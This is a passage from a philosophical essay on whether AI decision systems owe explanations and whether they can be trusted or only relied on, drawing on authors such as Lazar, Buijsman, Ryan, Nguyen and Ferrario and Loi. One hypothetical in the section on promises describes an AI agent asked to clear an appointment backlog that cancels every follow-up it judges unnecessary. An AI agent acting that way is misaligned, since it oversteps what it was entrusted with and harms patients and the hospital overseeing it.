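The student needs to know about patterns that hold across many cases, for example that GOV-1 almost never accepts anyone without a degree. She does not need to see inside the program, and an accurate list of the nodes that her application activated would not help her. Engineers can look for such patterns by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, although Vaassen concedes that they may mistake a correlation for a cause. He also thinks that people should hear about several ways to improve their chances, because the smallest change to an application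 may be the hardest to make. For example, one applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move house.

Vaassen admits that this knowledge has drawbacks. Rich families can act on it more easily, especially if the program favours expensive private universities. And if word gets out that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, students will join to improve their applications, and membership will become a poorer sign of ability. Similarly, if customers of the bank that gives reasons learn to look creditworthy without being so, that bank could become less accurate than the one that doesn't. This is a reason to tell people about things that make repayment more likely, such as lower debts, and to be wary of systems that rely on superficial signs.

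### Legitimate power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power instead of the individual's plans:

1. Governments and companies use AI systems to govern people, which means to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works.
2. Power over others is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-determination, even when its holders have good aims. It is permissible only if they follow legitimate procedures and have proper authority.
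3. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether those who govern them meet these conditions.
4. They can work this out only if the powerful are able to explain their decisions.
5. So the powerful have a duty to explain, and they owe it to the political community.

COMPAS illustrates the first two premises. Lazar writes that in the past, people could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through courts and legislatures. But the head of the company that makes COMPAS can tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, and the change may affect decisions in dozens of places.

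Whether the argument covers the silent bank depends on how much power the bank has. A small bank with many competitors hardly governs anyone, whereas a company whose credit scores every lender uses comes much closer to governing people. Vredenburgh similarly says that the explanations people need are less personal if the lenders in a society use a variety of scoring models.

### What the silent bank should disclose

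The three arguments call for different disclosures to different people:

| Argument | Who should get the explanation | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The person affected, with an expert to help her | The rules, the reasons for them, and what generally helps people to satisfy them |
| Vaassen | Anyone whose plans depend on the decision | Changes a person could make that would reliably affect the outcome |
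| Lazar | The political community | The rules, the suitability of the training data as evidence, the system's robustness, and its ability to decide for the right reasons |

Lazar's row is based on a summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which adds that his concern is not whether individuals understand their own results. None of the three arguments generally requires explaining how the system processed one application, but error rates alone would not be enough for any of them.

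Buijsman and others have proposed a middle course. The bank would publish the goal of its system, how engineers turned that goal into something the system could optimise, how well it performs and for whom, and how well human oversight and appeals work. It could do this even if the system were a black box. The public could then judge the system as a whole and protest against it, which would meet much of Lazar's demand.

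But it would not help the applicant contest her own refusal. Suppose the silent bank's records about her are correct, but its system treated the year she spent caring for her mother as a sign that she wouldn't repay. She would object to the weight the system gave to a true fact, but she can't do that unless she knows about it. Buijsman thinks only an explanation would let people make objections of this kind.

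The bank could instead let a loan officer decide her case from scratch, which might correct the mistake without anyone discovering its cause. This is a good remedy if she uses it, but she has to decide whether to appeal knowing only the one-in-five figure, and the system will continue to mark down other people who have cared for a parent.

So the refused applicant has a complaint even though the banks are equally accurate. Her complaint is mostly about the rules, which the silent bank could describe to everybody in advance, and less about her own case. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. "Poorly targeted" fairly describes a right that would give every refused applicant a printout of feature weights for her own application but no description of the rules.

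### Justifying a decision without explaining it

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that people who call for explainable AI should attach the demand to decisions rather than to the systems that make them. Some decisions call for an explanation whether a doctor or a computer makes them, and using AI for other decisions does not create that need. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system must be explainable before asking what it will decide.

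He says an explanation is useful for checking that a decision rests on acceptable considerations. The catch in his title is that people who already know which considerations are acceptable could write the rules themselves, so they don't need machine learning.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) agree with Robbins about decisions but reject the catch. A law school might accept that only college grades and admission-test scores should count, yet need machine learning to find which weighting of the two picks out the best students. Similarly, radiologists know that the edge of a mass on a scan matters but can't write a program that recognises an irregular edge.

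The paper itself proposes that people are owed a *justification*, not an explanation. This proposal relies on the distinction between a *motivating* reason, which is what moved someone to act, and a *normative* reason, which is what counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it, and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His motivating reason is clear, but he has no good normative reason, because he could have had a test without putting anyone else at risk.

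Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME are supposed to identify motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to a decision, but fail to do so. A justification needs only normative reasons, the ones that count in favor of the decision, and people can supply these for a black box. Suppose an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney. The hospital could justify this by comparing the patient's need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of healthy life with those of other patients, and by confirming that race and religion played no part. If the model is reliable and its decisions can be justified in this way, people can trust it without understanding it.

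Understanding a system isn't enough for trust either. The paper gives the example of a perfectly transparent queue that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood that rule would trust the queue less.

Babic and colleagues compare justification to the work of an appeal court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really went on in her mind. But a trial judge has written an opinion, whereas a black box gives no reasons, so somebody at the hospital has to compose them afterwards. A capable administrator could find respectable reasons for almost any place in the queue. Babic and colleagues also admit, in a footnote, that an appeal court would care about evidence that the judge had taken a bribe. What actually produced a decision therefore matters at least sometimes. If the kidney algorithm placed Tom low because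 of an error in how one laboratory records its results, his place would be just as arbitrary even if someone could defend it with a good argument about healthy years.

The proposal works better for the whole queue than for Tom. The hospital can check who received kidneys, how long they lived and whether any group did badly, and then defend the pattern or change it. If the pattern is defensible, Tom's place in the queue is justified in the way that a verdict from a fair trial is justified on Rawls's account, but this doesn't show that the algorithm put him in the right place.

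Babic and colleagues take a position close to Vredenburgh's. Her explanations also consist largely of normative reasons, and she too says that people rarely need to know the motives behind a particular decision. But unlike them, she wants the institution to state the rule it actually uses, so that people can argue about that rule rather than a substitute.

### The charge of a double standard

Opponents of explanation requirements often reply that human judgement is opaque too. London makes this point about medicine. Zerilli and colleagues made it about decisions in general in a 2019 paper on transparency, which Vaassen summarises. We accept decisions from judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. When a committee rejects a job applicant, it might say that her references were unconvincing, and we don't ask for the neural details. Demanding a full account of an AI system's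 workings would hold it to a higher standard than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard would be justified, and there are some good reasons to agree. People tend to make familiar mistakes, and a committee member who misread a reference can usually say so if a colleague questions her. A network's mistakes are harder to predict, as when Tesla's driver-assistance system mistook the full moon for a yellow traffic light. A loan officer's odd habits also affect only the applicants she sees, whereas a bank's automated system applies the same quirk to every applicant.

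Holding AI to the same standard as people would still favour the applicant. Banks, employers and courts already expect their staff to give reasons at the level of "your references were unconvincing", and the bank gives her none. Vaassen likewise notes that his own argument applies to people as well as AI, since a committee that hid its criteria would damage a student's autonomy just as GOV-1 does.

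The argument that human minds are opaque too does answer the demand to see a network's inner workings. It also shows a weakness in the reasons people give for a decision, which may be sincere and still wrong about what produced it. Vaassen mentions committees whose members unknowingly mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names. The sensible response is to audit the committees as well.

### Keeping the final decision explainable

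Buijsman doubts that anyone can yet properly explain what opaque systems do. Strictly requiring explanations would therefore keep these systems out of all high-stakes work, which he doesn't want. He proposes changing what they are used for, so that people can explain the *final decision* without referring to the AI system. Under this proposal, hospitals and companies should avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision itself, with a person only checking it.

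In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described a system that helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting hypotheses and further tests that would make the diagnosis less uncertain. It doesn't recommend a diagnosis. The doctors order the tests, interpret the results as they always have, and can explain the diagnosis by pointing to those results.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, tested an AI system as a replacement for one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. Unlike the radiologists in the MASAI trial, the remaining radiologist did not see the system's output. Two radiologists and the system all read the scans of 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare the pairings on the same women. One radiologist and the system detected 261 cancers, and two radiologists detected 250. According to Buijsman, a flag from either reader led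 to further tests, and doctors based the diagnosis on those tests.

**Approving insurance claims.** A health insurer uses an AI system to score claims. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores and checks a sample of them to make sure the system stays accurate. Claims with lower scores go to an employee, who is told only that the case is complicated and decides without help from the system. Employees approve a sizeable share of these claims. Because an employee makes every refusal, any customer whose claim is refused can get reasons from the person who decided it.

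In all three cases, nobody has to choose between obeying an unexplained output and overruling it, a choice people often got wrong in the experiments. The bank that gives no reasons could copy the insurer by approving high scores automatically and sending the other applications to loan officers, who would give reasons for any refusal. But if the officers are worse than the system at predicting who will repay, the bank might refuse loans to more than 40 good customers or lend to more people who can't repay.

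### People whom the system has already sorted

Buijsman's proposal depends on identifying the decision that matters, and each of his examples contains an earlier decision. A doctor can explain a sepsis diagnosis by the tests she ordered, but if the system never suggested the test that would have revealed the infection, her explanation will leave out the most important fact. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain skilled at choosing tests themselves, but this may become less likely the longer they use a system that chooses well.

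In breast screening, a woman may be called back only because the AI system flagged her scan. The clinic can tell her how often such flags are right, but not what looked wrong. Buijsman accepts that calling her back is a high-stakes decision. Screening services also often hold a meeting when two readers disagree, and the radiologists there would again have to accept or reject the flag without an explanation.

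When neither the radiologist nor the system flags a woman's scan, that is also a decision about her. If she later turns out to have cancer, the radiologist can look at the scan again and explain why she cleared it, but nobody can explain why the system did. With two human readers, there would have been a second person to ask. This is a real loss, though a small one compared with finding 11 more cancers, and a radiologist who missed a tumour often can't say much more than that she didn't see it.

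The insurance case has a more serious problem. Suppose people in each of two towns submit 1,000 valid claims, and the system refers 100 from one town and 300 from the other. If employees wrongly refuse 5% of the valid claims they examine, 5 people lose their money in the first town and 15 in the second. Many more people in the second town also have to wait. No employee has treated the towns differently, and each refusal comes with a reason. The individual explanations would therefore not reveal the pattern, but the insurer would find it by comparing referral rates. So customers need the facts about the whole system that Lazar's argument calls for, even when people make all the refusals.

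The insurer can divide the work this way because paying one valid claim doesn't harm the next customer. A hospital can't let the system make the favorable decisions and leave the unfavorable ones to people, because each patient who moves up the kidney queue pushes another down. The same is true of GOV-1 whenever there are more good candidates than positions. Social media companies face a different obstacle, since their systems flag more posts than human reviewers could handle.

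For the kidney queue, the hospital could have doctors rank the patients and give Tom their reasons, but this would lose any lives that a more accurate ranking would have saved. Or it could use the black box and give him only a defence of the overall pattern. It would be better, if possible, to follow the law school example and have people agree on which factors may count, use machine learning to find the weights, and publish the resulting formula. Tom could then calculate his own place and dispute it. How much other patients would lose depends on how closely the formula matches the black box, which the hospital can measure before it chooses.

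## Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on

The woman whom the bank refused without explanation has a complaint against the bank, but it would be odd for her to say that its software had wronged her. Many philosophers similarly think that people can trust each other, and perhaps banks and hospitals, but can only rely on a program.

### Disappointment and betrayal

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used him as a clock because his habits were so regular. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were depending on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them.

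Baier also describes customers who keep buying food from a local shop after someone has poisoned some of it. They may count on security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They still rely on these people but no longer trust them. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill.

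Later philosophers mostly agreed that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed, but many dropped the requirement that it involve expecting goodwill. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her. Katherine Hawley held that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it.

Ryan adds a third family to the affective and normative accounts. On the *rational* account, trust is a prediction that the other party will do something, whatever its motives. He compares the three accounts using five components, which the scan classifier meets only in part:

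| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Scan classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other party will do the thing | Required | Required | Required | The radiologist can have it |
| Belief that it is competent | Required | Required | Required | She can have this too |
| Vulnerability if it fails | Required | Required | Required | A patient may die of a missed tumour |
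| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | It can only disappoint |
| Motivation | Irrelevant | Goodwill | A commitment to the relationship | It has neither |

### Ryan's argument

Ryan uses these accounts to argue that nobody can trust an AI system:

1. To trust someone is to expect them to act from goodwill, or to honour a commitment for which they are answerable.
2. An AI system has no goodwill and can't be answerable for what it does.
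3. The rational account ignores motives, so what it describes is only reliance.
4. So people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it, and something that nobody can trust can't be trustworthy.

He supports the third premise with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which seems wrong. People also trust others who have a poor record, for example when they make peace with enemies who have broken their word before. O'Neill adds that competent people with the same evidence should reach the same view of someone's reliability, but may differ over whether to trust that person.

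To support the second premise, Ryan argues that goodwill requires feelings, and that being answerable requires understanding what others expect and being a proper target for blame. He discusses Herman Tavani's example of a driverless car whose robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, will not drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but agrees it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming did not allow it to do otherwise.

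People can still trust a machine by mistake. Ryan thinks that encouraging them to do so would make trust between people less valuable, lead them to attribute human qualities to machines, and shift responsibility away from those who make and use AI. On responsibility, he is replying to Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for everything it does. Ryan finds it absurd that a carmaker could deny responsibility for a crash caused by a fault in its driverless car's decision-making.

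The concern about responsibility is the most serious of the three, but it depends on what people do after they start calling AI trustworthy, and Ryan offers little evidence about that. The European guidelines he criticises also call for people to be accountable for AI systems, and drivers talk about trustworthy brakes without excusing the garage that fitted them. However, a chatbot can generate the words "I'm sorry, that was my mistake", which makes it easier for a manufacturer to blame the chatbot than to blame a set of brakes.

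### A climber and her rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can trust objects, not only beings with motives. A beginner hanging from a climbing rope relies on it for her life, but she keeps testing it and telling herself it will hold. An experienced climber depends on the rope just as much but doesn't think about it. On Nguyen's view, only the experienced climber fully trusts the rope.

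He defines trusting something to do a job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. For the climber, this means being disposed both to accept that the rope will hold and to resist reopening the matter. A strong enough reason, such as a visible cut in the rope, can still make her question it.

A beginning climber may know that modern ropes almost never break and still worry. One training method tries to get rid of that worry by having her jump repeatedly from just above her last anchor point until falling bores her. Nguyen noticed the opposite change in himself after a head-on collision. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought as well of their intentions, but he could no longer stop wondering whether they would swerve.

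Nguyen says people can feel betrayed by objects because they have made those objects part of how they think and act, though he doesn't claim that an object such as a rope deserves moral criticism. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but people react more sharply when a car's steering suddenly fails. He compares this reaction to feeling betrayed by one's own memory.

Sanford Goldberg suggests that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really blaming the company that made it. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding about an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. Similarly, the London mammography system's recall threshold would have been wrong for the newer scans even if its makers had had the best intentions.

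Other philosophers think people can trust objects. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people really do trust ladders to hold them, and that this is a problem for the usual distinction between trust and reliance. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in people, objects and our own senses that comes before we can form justified beliefs. She does not think this trust is reliance with goodwill or commitment added.

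The unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes goes beyond reliance, so Ryan's first premise is too narrow if it is meant to cover everything people call trust. But Nguyen presents this attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind people have in each other. Ryan could accept that and still say that a classifier can't betray anyone in Baier's sense.

Unquestioning trust is also risky in a hospital. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study paid less attention when they had the better AI, and a radiologist who had stopped questioning the London system might not have noticed that it was recalling too many women. In its introduction to an interview with Nguyen, the Prindle Institute warns that such trust in technology puts people at the mercy of large corporations.

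Nobody has time to question everything. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who questions the reliability of memory in general, because she studies how it fails, but never doubts her own recollection of breakfast. In a hospital, two people could share this work. An engineer could check the classifier's recall rate every week so that a radiologist doesn't have to question it with each scan.

### What a classifier ought to do

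Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, agree with Ryan that an AI system may have no goodwill or character. They conclude that goodwill is the wrong test for trustworthiness, since people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without deciding whether it has a mind.

They also consider a version of Hawley's view in which an AI system's design gives it commitments. The problem is that the design can be bad. If a cancer classifier's design leaves out the simplest kind of tumour, and its commitments come only from that design, it keeps all of them while missing tumours that any such classifier ought to find. Hawley's view also lets people be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, but a self-driving car that won't take anyone anywhere isn't trustworthy.

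Simion and Kelp instead derive obligations from functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, which explains why hearts still exist. A heart that doesn't pump properly is malfunctioning, even though nobody designed it and it can't make promises. An AI system can likewise get its function from a history of success or from its design. It is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to do what its function requires, and the context determines how strong that disposition must be.

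This explains why "trustworthy" means more than "regular". A classifier that always labelled scans from one machine "recall" would be perfectly predictable but bad at detecting cancer. The account also gives a reason for the long lists of qualities that companies and governments want from trustworthy AI. A quality belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to do what it ought to do.

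Having function-based obligations doesn't make a classifier answerable. Nobody blames a heart for failing to pump blood, even though it ought to. Ryan could call the classifier "reliable for its purpose" instead of trustworthy and lose very little. The purpose can also be a bad one. A chatbot designed to get lonely people to spend money could meet its function-based obligations very well, and its customers would still be foolish to trust it. Simion and Kelp could reply that it is a trustworthy sales tool but not a trustworthy companion. That is fair, but customers would then need to know which function the company gave it.

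### Promises from an assistant

Unlike the scan classifier, a language model might produce a message telling a patient, "I'll remind you about your appointment on Friday." If trust means relying on someone to keep a commitment, such a message may seem to provide the commitment that the classifier's output lacks.

When a person promises to send a patient a reminder on Friday, she gains a reason to do it, and the patient can blame her if she forgets. She can then apologise and make up for it. An AI assistant that says the same thing may have no reminder function and no record of the conversation by Friday, in which case its words could not lead to a reminder. Even if the reminder function works, the assistant loses nothing by failing to send the reminder.

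The promise still matters, because it gives the patient fair reason to expect the hospital to keep it. If a receptionist says a doctor will call, she commits the clinic as well as herself. A hospital that lets software make promises to patients should either make sure they are kept or stop the software from making them. On Simion and Kelp's view, one could add that keeping such promises has become part of what the assistant ought to do.

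It is harder to say whether a language model could meet Karen Jones's later account of trustworthiness, on which a trustworthy person treats others' counting on her as a reason to do what they expect. An assistant may give more careful answers when a user writes that a lot depends on them, but it is unclear whether the assistant is then treating the user's dependence as a reason. Ryan would say it is not, because he thinks nothing matters to a system without conscious feelings. He also limits his argument to narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and many of today's assistants don't fit that description well. But doing more kinds of task doesn't by itself give a system feelings or make it answerable.

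AI agents fit one part of Baier's account quite well. She analyses trust as *entrusting*, in which one person gives another some control over something she values and some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy, however kind his intentions, because he has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to clear a backlog of appointments, and the agent cancels every follow-up visit that its model rates as unnecessary. The agent has overstepped in much the same way. The hospital can limit what the agent may cancel without first deciding whether this was a betrayal.

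### Reliance without checking

Ryan's third premise is that an account of trust without motives describes only reliance. Mark Coeckelbergh proposes a middle category. He accepts that machines don't meet the usual criteria for trust, but says they may appear to us as "quasi-others" and so help to establish a "quasi-trust". Ryan replies that this is just misplaced trust. A patient's belief that a care robot is concerned about her doesn't make it concerned, and the company that sells the robot may profit from her mistake.

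This is a good reply to any view on which appearing to be a companion is enough, but it works less well against accounts that attribute no feelings to the machine. In 2020, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed one such account, in which to trust something is to rely on it without monitoring it. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) develops this idea by distinguishing three kinds of trust. *Simple trust* is relying on something without monitoring it and without any belief about whether it is trustworthy. *Reflective trust* is only the belief that it is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic trust* combines that belief with reliance without monitoring.

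They illustrate the possibilities with four doctors who use the same medical AI system:

- One has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers, so she now checks it very little.
- Another also believes that it does what it promises, but only under supervision, and keeps checking it for obvious mistakes.
- An enthusiast hardly checks it either, because colleagues praised it or because the interface is easy to use.
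- A newcomer has never used it, has no view of its trustworthiness yet and checks everything.

The experienced doctor and the enthusiast behave alike, but only the experienced doctor has good grounds for trust. Ferrario and Loi also borrow a condition from Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who say that trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to imagine the system getting worse. If the experienced doctor would notice and start checking again, her trust is probably warranted. The enthusiast would carry on as before, because the interface would be just as pleasant.

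"Only reliance" covers two different situations. A hospital may rely on a blood analyser that it tests every morning with samples whose results it already knows, or on one that it never tests. Nobody in either case has to believe that the analyser cares about patients. Ryan can fairly call both cases reliance, but his third premise gives no reason to ignore the difference.

This thinner notion of trust loses Baier's distinction between trusting and relying. If the sexist employer's female staff stop watching him because the legal penalties plainly work, they trust him on this account, whereas Baier would say they are relying on his fear. Her distinction matters a great deal to the women, who would want to know how he would treat them if the law changed. It matters less with an analyser, which has no hidden attitude that could affect its behaviour if the law changed.

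### Trusting the people behind the system

Ryan doesn't object to trusting the people and organisations that build and use AI. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani propose that people can trust networks of humans, groups and artificial agents, such as the one involved in an eBay auction. Ryan answers that users trust the company, or the people in it, to deal with fraud, but only rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest suitable products. He says trusting an organisation doesn't mean trusting each of its parts, just as a passenger may resent an airline for poor service without resenting any particular member of staff.

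*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, defines trustworthy AI as requiring both that the technology be reliable and that the other agents involved be trustworthy. Requiring both is sensible for the breast clinic, because a manufacturer may honestly believe that a poor classifier is good, or may sell a good one while hiding its poor test results.

The patient usually knows nothing about the manufacturer or the classifier, but she knows her doctor, or at least knows that a doctor is involved. Ferrario and Loi therefore suggest that the public has to trust the AI system and the person who uses it as a pair.

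Ferrario and Loi do not think that explanations build a doctor's trust in an AI system, which is what people usually mean when they say that explanations build trust in AI. On their account, an explanation would have to help justify the doctor's belief that the system is reliable, and that belief would have to lead her to check it less. They think neither happens, because tests show whether the system is reliable, and studying an explanation is a way of checking it. A doctor who reads every explanation is monitoring the system closely, so in their sense she does not trust it much.

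The patient, however, may have reason to trust a doctor and an AI system more because the doctor checks the system. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a skin-cancer classifier. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. An explanation then shows that the pixels that contributed most to its prediction are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. If explanations regularly help him catch errors like this, he and the classifier are more reliable together. The public can therefore trust AI in medicine only if it trusts doctors to question the AI's predictions.

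Ferrario and Loi consider the objection that a patient might trust a classifier more after learning that its developers had used explanations to find and fix its faults. They answer that the fixes show up in later tests, so the patient can judge the classifier by those tests. It would be a mistake to prefer an explainable model tested on little data to an opaque one that had succeeded in many more varied cases.

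This answer raises the question of why patients shouldn't go by tests of the pair as well. Ferrario and Loi say that such data are harder to produce, and that patients are unlikely to see figures for a particular doctor because a bad result would shame her and her hospital. They say explainability can stand in for the missing figures.

That overstates how much a patient can learn from an explanation. The MASAI trial has since tested radiologists and software together, but did not report figures for individual radiologists. In most of the experiments with human users, explanations did little to help people catch a system's errors. The dermatologist also needs to know that the highlighted pixels actually drove the prediction.

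Ferrario and Loi describe how an explanation *could* support trust, and they call for research on whether it does. Until someone shows that a particular kind of explanation helps a particular kind of doctor catch errors, a patient learns little from hearing that her doctor's software provides explanations.

### How much of the dispute is about words

In a 2025 survey, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Giorgia Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Much of the disagreement about AI is over which extra factor deserves the name. Suppose the radiologist has read the classifier's test results and no longer double-checks the scans it labels "clear". Everyone can agree on these facts and still describe them differently:

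| View | Does she trust the classifier? |
|---|---|
| Ryan | No, she relies on it, because it has no goodwill and can't be answerable |
| Nguyen | Yes, if she has become disposed not to question its labels |
| Ferrario and Loi | Yes, if she stopped checking because she believes that it is trustworthy |
| Simion and Kelp | She may, and it deserves her trust if it is strongly disposed to do what its function requires |

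These philosophers can all accept that she has stopped checking without claiming that the classifier wishes her patients well. Most of the conflict in the table would disappear if they replaced the word "trust" with the longer descriptions.

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the question as one of *conceptual engineering*, asking what a concept should do for us and whether changing it would help. This seems a better approach than searching for the one true meaning of "trust". People already say they trust ropes, colleagues and banks, and they are unlikely to stop. Baier's narrower concept is still worth keeping, because someone who has been betrayed can demand an apology or explanation, which makes no sense when a rope breaks.

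Some of the disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. Suppose a developer leaves an obvious type of tumour out of a classifier's design, and the classifier works exactly as planned. Simion and Kelp can still criticise it for failing to do what classifiers of its kind ought to do, while a hospital that judged it only against the manufacturer's specification would have no complaint. Ryan could make the same criticism by saying that the developer had a duty to do better, which has the advantage of identifying someone who can fix the design and compensate the patients.

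The hospital must also decide when its radiologists may stop checking the classifier's results. Whether their attitude is called "reliance" or "trust" doesn't determine whether it is safe or a mistake. They need evidence that the classifier works on their patients, and someone has to notice if it stops working.

Future systems could make the dispute more substantial. A system might track its promises over months, understand that a patient was depending on it, and change its plans to avoid letting her down. It might then be trustworthy on Jones's account, while Ryan would still ask whether it felt anything and whether blaming it made sense. The two sides would disagree about how to treat the system and whether the patient could demand anything from it as well as from the hospital.

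## Reliability or trust as the aim

A hospital has to decide what it is trying to improve, even if it leaves philosophers to settle whether its radiologists "trust" the classifier or "rely" on it. Manufacturers and governments that say they want trustworthy AI have to make the same decision. They may have any of four aims, and a step that serves one can damage the others.

### Four aims

Suppose the classifier reads 90 of every 100 scans correctly, and radiologists without it read 80 correctly. The hospital then buys new X-ray machines, and the classifier reads only 70 of every 100 scans from them correctly. The manufacturer knows this from its own tests but doesn't tell the hospital. When radiologists complain, the manufacturer redesigns the screen so that every flag comes with a red patch over the densest tissue, whatever the network responded to. In the next staff survey, the share of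 radiologists who say they trust the classifier rises from 40% to 85%. They now defer to the classifier whenever their own reading differs, so they read 70 of every 100 scans correctly, ten fewer than if they had switched it off.

| Aim | What has to change | Result at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Raising trust | What people think or say about the system | Success |
| Deserving trust | The conduct of the people responsible and, on some accounts, what the system is disposed to do | Failure, because the manufacturer hid the fault |
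| Reliability | How often the system is right in the conditions where people use it | Failure, because it fell from 90% to 70% |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | Failure, because the radiologists accept all its errors |

Making a system reliable is also a different aim from getting good outcomes. A reliable system does no good if nobody follows it, and users who know when to ignore an unreliable one may come to little harm.

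Researchers on explainable AI have often conflated the first and fourth aims. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of their work, discusses the "explainability-trust hypothesis", which links explaining a system to increasing trust in it. Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, showed that an explanation can give people good reason not to trust a prediction. Yet they described the general purpose of explanations as "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided the explanations are faithful. The survey objects that this aim favours using explanations to recognise correct predictions and neglects using them to spot wrong ones.

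### O'Neill on misplaced trust

O'Neill argues in her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that more trust is a "stupid" aim. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust, and a campaign to restore public trust in fund managers would only have helped him.

O'Neill also thinks polls ask the wrong question. If someone asks whether you trust primary school teachers, a sensible answer is "To do what?" She trusts one teacher she knows to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A survey about trust in AI has the same fault, because a single trust score can't show what people trust the system to do. A radiologist, for example, may have good reason to accept the classifier's labels on most scans but not on scans of women with implants.

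O'Neill would judge people by whether they are competent, honest and reliable. This is much harder than measuring attitudes because, as she explains in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. The number of people who trust something also doesn't show that it deserves trust. Fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, she says, and so can 85% of the radiologists in a hospital.

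Distrust is not necessarily safer than trust. O'Neill gives the example of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it was more dangerous than measles.

### The case for reliability

If more trust is a poor aim, reliability is the obvious alternative. The case for it goes as follows:

1. People who set an aim need a way to tell whether they have reached it.
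2. Engineers can measure reliability by comparing a system's outputs with what turned out to be true.
3. A manufacturer can raise trust by persuasion alone, but persuasion doesn't reduce a system's errors.
4. Nobody holds an instrument responsible for being unreliable. If we describe AI in the same way, responsibility stays with the people who make and use it.
5. So manufacturers and regulators should aim at reliability, and let people trust or not as they see fit.

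The argument depends mostly on its third premise, as the redesigned screen shows. The first two premises matter less than they seem to, because pollsters can measure trust too. Unlike a measure of trust, a reliability figure depends on how the system performs.

The fourth premise addresses Ryan's worry that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people behind it. But a reliability figure can serve as an excuse. If a manufacturer advertises 90% sensitivity and the classifier misses a woman's tumour, the manufacturer can reply that her tumour was among the 10% it was expected to miss, though someone must still be held responsible for deciding that 90% was good enough.

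The argument also leaves out the fourth aim, appropriate reliance, which a more reliable classifier does not guarantee.

### Dorsch and Deroy's proposal

In 2024 the philosophers Dorsch and Deroy argued that AI needs to be reliable and to show its users how reliable it is, but that it doesn't need to be morally trustworthy, even if that were possible.

Dorsch and Deroy take trust to be the expectation that someone will do the right thing for the right reasons, and they think it is useful mainly when there is no track record to go on. For example, you might let your partner cut your hair with no evidence that they can do it well, because you know they care how you would feel and will be careful. Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to systems that have learned from cases with known answers. These systems do have a track record, so people don't need to rely on good character instead.

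Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps American child-welfare staff decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score, such as 18 out of 20, that predicts how likely the services are to be involved with the family in the long term. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and below it a staff member called the screener decides. She may have information that the tool lacks. For instance, she may know that separated parents are repeatedly reporting each other out of spite, whereas the tool tends to raise the score with each report.

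Giving the tool a conscience would not help her judge whether a score is right. Even if it had emotions and reported that fear had led it to a score of 18, she would still have to find out what in the case justified the fear. Dorsch and Deroy think a confidence level would help her more, because she should respond differently to a score of 18 if the tool's confidence is 80% than if it is 20%. They also think the tool should give the reason for its confidence, such as a parent's recent drug charge, and show how far its confidence would fall without it. So they do want explanations, to help her decide when to rely on the score.

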